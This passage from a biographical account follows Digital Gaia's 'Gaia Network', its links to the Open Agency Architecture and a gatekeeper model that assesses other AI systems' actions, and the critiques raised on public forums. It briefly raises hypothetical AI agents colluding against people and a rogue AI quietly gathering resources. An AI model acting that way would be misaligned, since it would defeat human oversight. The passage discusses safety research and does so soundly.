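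By then the company was pitching a "co-pilot" for the food and farming industry and putting less emphasis on credits. It planned to use the grant to add data, improve its models, integrate ChatGPT more closely, find partners and expand its network of scientists tenfold, though $4,000 would have covered little of this work.

The follow-up application came from a "Gaia Consortium" with a nearly identical slogan. Gitcoin's *The Gaia Consortium* (2023) dates it to 10 November 2023 and shows no amount raised. An automated review in February 2024 judged the project credible but found no specific account of progress since the earlier funding or explicit lessons from it.

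## From land management to AI safety, 2023 to the present

Digital Gaia built its software to advise farmers, but also came to see the software as a way out of global crises, including those that AI might cause. The company made that case in "The Gaia Attractor", an undated essay that is probably from 2023, because it mentions work under way since 2022.

### The Gaia attractor

Digital Gaia's essay *A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* starts from the "metacrisis", a term Daniel Schmachtenberger popularised for the combined danger from powerful technology and short-term economic competition. Schmachtenberger expects it to end in either chaotic breakdown or authoritarian control. The essay calls these outcomes attractors, states that the world tends to drift towards, and proposes a third, Gaia, in which people and ecosystems cooperate and all benefit.

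The obstacle is "Moloch", a nickname for coordination failures such as overgrazing a shared pasture. Digital Gaia counted existing AI systems among these failures because wealthy technology firms had developed them to protect their market positions and were rushing them into uses such as advertising.

The company's optimism came from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, in which he argues that evolution and human culture tend to produce ever larger forms of cooperation. Writing, markets and the internet each helped more people work together. Digital Gaia thought the next step would be a network of AI assistants, one for each farm, firm or community, though it accepted that Wright's trend was no guarantee.

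Its main example is a story about Fatima, who leads a community farm in Mexico and can't get enough fertiliser. Her local agronomist uses the network to find out why one old maize variety grows well in poor soil, and learns that it hosts bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. The network alerts other farmers, who buy Fatima's seed, and a plant scientist negotiates a share of the rights for the community before transferring the bacteria to other crops. Global fertiliser use on maize eventually falls by half.

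The maize story illustrates information sharing well, but it contains no coordination failure, because everyone in it gains from cooperating as soon as they learn about the maize. In an overfished sea, each crew may know exactly how few fish are left and still gain by catching more. An assistant that serves one crew well might help it do that. To stop overfishing, the crews need an agreement that they can monitor and enforce. Kaufmann later proposed using the network for this too, to help design and monitor contracts and treaties, but conceded that it wouldn't by itself resolve conflicts of power and interest.

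### A route to the Open Agency Architecture

In December 2023, Kaufmann and Leventov presented the Gaia Network to AI safety researchers on LessWrong. They dated the design to 2018, when Kaufmann was still at Google, but now described it as a practical route to the Open Agency Architecture (OAA).

OAA is David "davidad" Dalrymple's proposal for benefiting from advanced AI without letting it act unchecked. AI systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) would help build a detailed simulation of the world. People would state their preferences in broad terms, including the catastrophes they want to avoid. Developers would then train an AI inside the simulation and verify mathematically that it respects those limits before it acts in the real world. The proof applies to the simulation, so it protects people only as far as the simulation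 is accurate. OAA later grew into Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

Kaufmann and Leventov agreed with most of Dalrymple's reasoning. Like him, they wanted to get through the most dangerous period safely, and they considered this more urgent than teaching AI everything that humans value. They also agreed that people should express preferences about the state of the world, such as how high a river may rise, instead of designing rewards for an AI. Farmers and townspeople can bargain over a river level, which few could do with a reward function.

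Their disagreement was about who would build the world model and why anyone would help. A central model would need contributions from nearly all scientists and industrial researchers. Kaufmann and Leventov doubted that the kind of collaboration used at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could grow a thousandfold without breaking down. In their design, people would build small models because they needed them, and would connect them once exchanging information became financially worthwhile. They compared the result to the Web. Anyone could publish a model, rival models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicted best.

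They also expected small models to stay closer to reality. OAA separates building the model from carrying out plans. A Gaia agent would do both for one place or system, so a farm's agent would forecast the harvest, advise the farmer and then observe what the field produced. A bad forecast would show up within a season. This feedback is useful for crops but much less so for AI catastrophes, because the network would have to prevent the first one with no earlier cases to learn from.

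The two proposals also differ in how much proof they require. Dalrymple wanted models written using infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for situations in which no single probability distribution is trustworthy. Kaufmann and Leventov would start with ordinary Bayesian tools and switch to infra-Bayesian ones when those were ready. They thought a formal guarantee based on an oversimplified model could create false certainty. That concern is fair, but starting without guarantees gives up the feature that most distinguishes OAA from ordinary risk assessment.

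Kaufmann and Leventov expected even a partial Gaia Network to help, whereas an unfinished OAA might provide little protection. If much of the economy ran through the network, a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources in secret. That benefit depends on wide adoption, but one of the two admitted in the comments that a network with few models would give users little or no reason to join. The same commenter called Gaia a milder version of OAA's top-down approach and favoured letting start-ups build separate tools first.

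Kaufmann and Leventov also had to explain why false information wouldn't ruin an open network. Part of their answer is that Bayesian updating is reversible. Suppose the network gives a claim even odds (1:1). Someone then submits a forged study whose results would be nine times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds rise to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If users later discover the forgery, they can divide by nine and return to 1:1, because the network never deletes old entries. The correction fails only if a model has set a probability to exactly 0 or 1, since no evidence can then change it.

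This makes errors easier to repair, but someone must still detect the forgery, and a farmer who has already planted on bad advice has still lost the season. Kaufmann and Leventov went further and compared the network to an immune system, which grows stronger as it meets more threats. The comparison holds only if the network can recognise bad models. Its trust models were meant to do this, but the two had not finished building them.

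They cited Fangorn, a prototype from the first half of 2023, as evidence that the design was practical. Digital Gaia developed it with Savimbo, an organisation that manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The team used ChatGPT to turn expert knowledge and field reports into model code; OAA also uses AI for this task. The team then combined the projects' own reports with satellite data to assess their environmental results. A shortage of funding kept Fangorn from becoming a finished product.

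### Kaufmann's primer

Kaufmann wrote most of the second post, a primer from January 2024. The first post focused on what the network was and why it mattered for AI, so the primer explains how people would use it.

One user is a plant geneticist testing a new strain of maize. The geneticist needs a flat prior for the strain's effect, so the analysis doesn't assume the result it is testing, and a sharp prior based on earlier research for background assumptions, such as how rain affects yield. Collecting those background numbers by hand from thousands of papers is slow, and researchers often skip it. On the Gaia Network, the geneticist would label each quantity using a shared vocabulary, and the software would fetch a pooled estimate from every connected study. When the new study was finished, the network would share the study's updated estimates but not its raw data.

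If a second study of a question borrows the first one's result as its prior, its published estimate already includes the first study, so pooling the two would count the first study twice. This resembles the "blind leading the blind" effect in Kaufmann's 2021 paper, where two agents reinforce each other's mistakes. Kaufmann pointed out that researchers can switch off the borrowed priors to see what their own data add, and the network's record of contributions might allow an automatic correction. The primer leaves out the mathematics needed to tell whether it does.

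The same records would help a foundation award prizes for research. The network would measure how much each study reduced uncertainty in other people's models, using free energy as the unit. Kaufmann thought this better than counting citations, which measure popularity, but accepted that figures from different fields would need adjusting before anyone compared them. Predicting which new research would reduce uncertainty most would then let funders pay for it in advance.

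Kaufmann expected most demand to come from "decision engines", programs that use the network's models to compare plans. A farm manager could test seeds and planting methods on a simulated farm. A food company could ask which investments would best protect its supplies from drought, using models that its suppliers had agreed to share.

Kaufmann then applied decision engines to AI safety. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had proposed an "AI scientist", a broad probabilistic world model that would act as a gatekeeper and judge the risk of other AI systems' actions. It would need to allow for its own ignorance, which a decision engine could do by consulting many models. In the simplest version,

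P(harm | action) = Σ P(m) P(harm | action, m),

where the sum runs over the available models and P(m) is the probability that model m is right.

Suppose an AI proposes releasing a new microbe that helps crops grow, and the gatekeeper blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. One model, which has a 90% probability of being right, puts the risk at 0.1%. Another, with a 10% probability, puts it at 20%. A gatekeeper that used only the likelier model would approve the release. Averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives a risk of about 2.1%, so the gatekeeper blocks the release. These invented numbers show why a diverse network could be safer than a single model. But if no model in the network includes the way the microbe does harm, averaging can't reveal it.

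For Kaufmann, the main attraction was that nobody would have to build these parts specially for AI safety. Farmers, firms and scientists would create them for their own reasons, and safety would be a "fringe benefit". This is the primer's most distinctive idea, and it is only partly convincing. Ordinary customers will pay for models of weather, soil and supply chains, but it is harder to see who, apart from funders concerned with safety, would pay for a good model of how an AI might deceive its developers.

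### Scepticism and the missing safeguards

Agustín Covarrubias, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spent about two hours with both posts and remained "deeply skeptical". The plan required scientists to change how they plan, fund and publish research, and businesses to adopt a complicated system, all before AI became dangerous. Covarrubias added that most scientists barely know Bayesian methods and that it was unclear why companies building AGI would submit to the network.

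The reply, evidently by Leventov, accepted that Gaia was unlikely to succeed or be adopted by people. It argued that OAA faced even worse odds, and that Gaia too was infeasible unless AI tools did most of the work. This is hard to reconcile with Kaufmann's primer, which describes the remaining work on infrastructure and modelling as cheap and the technology as already available. The primer's description may be true of a small network, but the larger one depended on progress in AI that had not yet happened.

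Leventov suggested that the AGI companies might join because they considered the approach safe or because others pressured them, and noted that every AI safety plan has the problem of getting them to join. That is true, but it weakens the claim that existing incentives would be enough.

Covarrubias also suspected that the project was a solution looking for a problem, since it had begun outside AI safety. Leventov answered that AI speeds up the competition behind other global risks, so a coordination tool naturally serves both purposes. Covarrubias found this "decently convincing" but still doubted the project's overall feasibility, and said that a convincing early product could address the remaining doubts.

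On LessWrong, a reader of *Gaia Network* asked how the network's designers would stop bad actors from using it to obtain dual-use information. A model of how a crop disease spreads, for example, could help farmers contain the disease or help an attacker choose where to release it.

The designers acknowledged in reply that trust models and ways to detect collusion did not follow from the basic architecture, and that they had not developed them. They thought such mechanisms "should be doable", but called this "a research bet, not a 100% certainty". They based their confidence on the researcher Eric Drexler's six principles for preventing AI systems from colluding, which still needed formal testing. They also expected to need conventional governance for a very long time, perhaps forever.

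Most of that answer concerns collusion, but the question was about misuse. A person who wants to spread a crop disease doesn't need to collude with anyone if the network will answer the right query. Only access rules and law enforcement address that case, and the designers left the details of both open. In the first post, Kaufmann and Leventov had already listed as unsolved the risk that AI agents in the network might collude against people, and that the rewards for building better agents could encourage developers to make them more general and harder to control.

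### "Everything safety"

Kaufmann and Leventov also took their ideas to SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs project leads with new AI safety researchers. They advised two projects, one on the engineering and economics of using Gaia for AI safety and the other on measuring safety through free energy. Walters, a physicist and software developer, joined them through SPAR in February 2024.

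By the time their talk to Levin's group came out that August, Kaufmann and colleagues had moved in different directions, and Kaufmann described their subject as "not AI safety, but everything safety". They were working on the safety of autonomous vehicle fleets and on ways to prevent overharvesting in fisheries, and had more recently turned to the financial system. In all three areas, people can gain from risks that partly fall on others, as when a driver cuts in, a crew overfishes or a bank takes on too much debt. Kaufmann had left Google to model much the same problem in the economy and the environment.

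The vehicle work led to a February 2025 paper by Walters and colleagues, including Kaufmann, Justice Sefas of the University of British Columbia and Thomas Kopinski of the South Westphalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany. They studied how to measure and limit risk when many AI agents act together, and found that simulated traffic became safer as more cars had software that could switch them to cautious driving. The paper probably grew out of the SPAR project on free energy, since the topic matches and the paper's code repository dates from May 2024, three months after Walters joined.

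Walters and Kopinski gave their affiliation as Gaia Lab. ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab*, a July 2025 entry on the wiki of a German research network, describes a decentralised group working on AI safety and collective intelligence. The lab wants to connect world models in a safe global network that gradually approaches general intelligence. This resembles Kaufmann and Leventov's idea but is more ambitious about AGI, since Kaufmann and Leventov had left open whether AGIs should be allowed to join. The entry doesn't mention Kaufmann, so it is unclear whether they have a formal role there.

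### Kaufmann's present role

The 2025 paper lists Kaufmann's affiliation as Primordia Co. It is the only known source that connects them with the company, and it doesn't give their position. What Primordia does, when it started and whether Kaufmann founded it are unknown.

In November 2025, nine months after the paper, The Org still listed Kaufmann as Digital Gaia's chief technology officer. Kaufmann may have held both roles, but such profiles often stay online after someone leaves, and this one seems to have the wrong year for Kaufmann's departure from Google. The paper is better evidence of where they worked in early 2025, because authors normally supply their own affiliations.

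Digital Gaia's status is also unconfirmed. Harvey's speaker page suggests the company was still active in October 2024. The Org's profile is more recent but has no information about the company's products, staff or customers.

The February 2025 paper is Kaufmann's latest known publication. In the first Gaia Network post, Kaufmann and Leventov promised a complete paper, an engineering roadmap and a research roadmap, and in the primer they planned further papers on the network's economics. As of October 2026, the latest post on Kaufmann's LessWrong profile was the primer, *Gaia Network*, from 18 January 2024.
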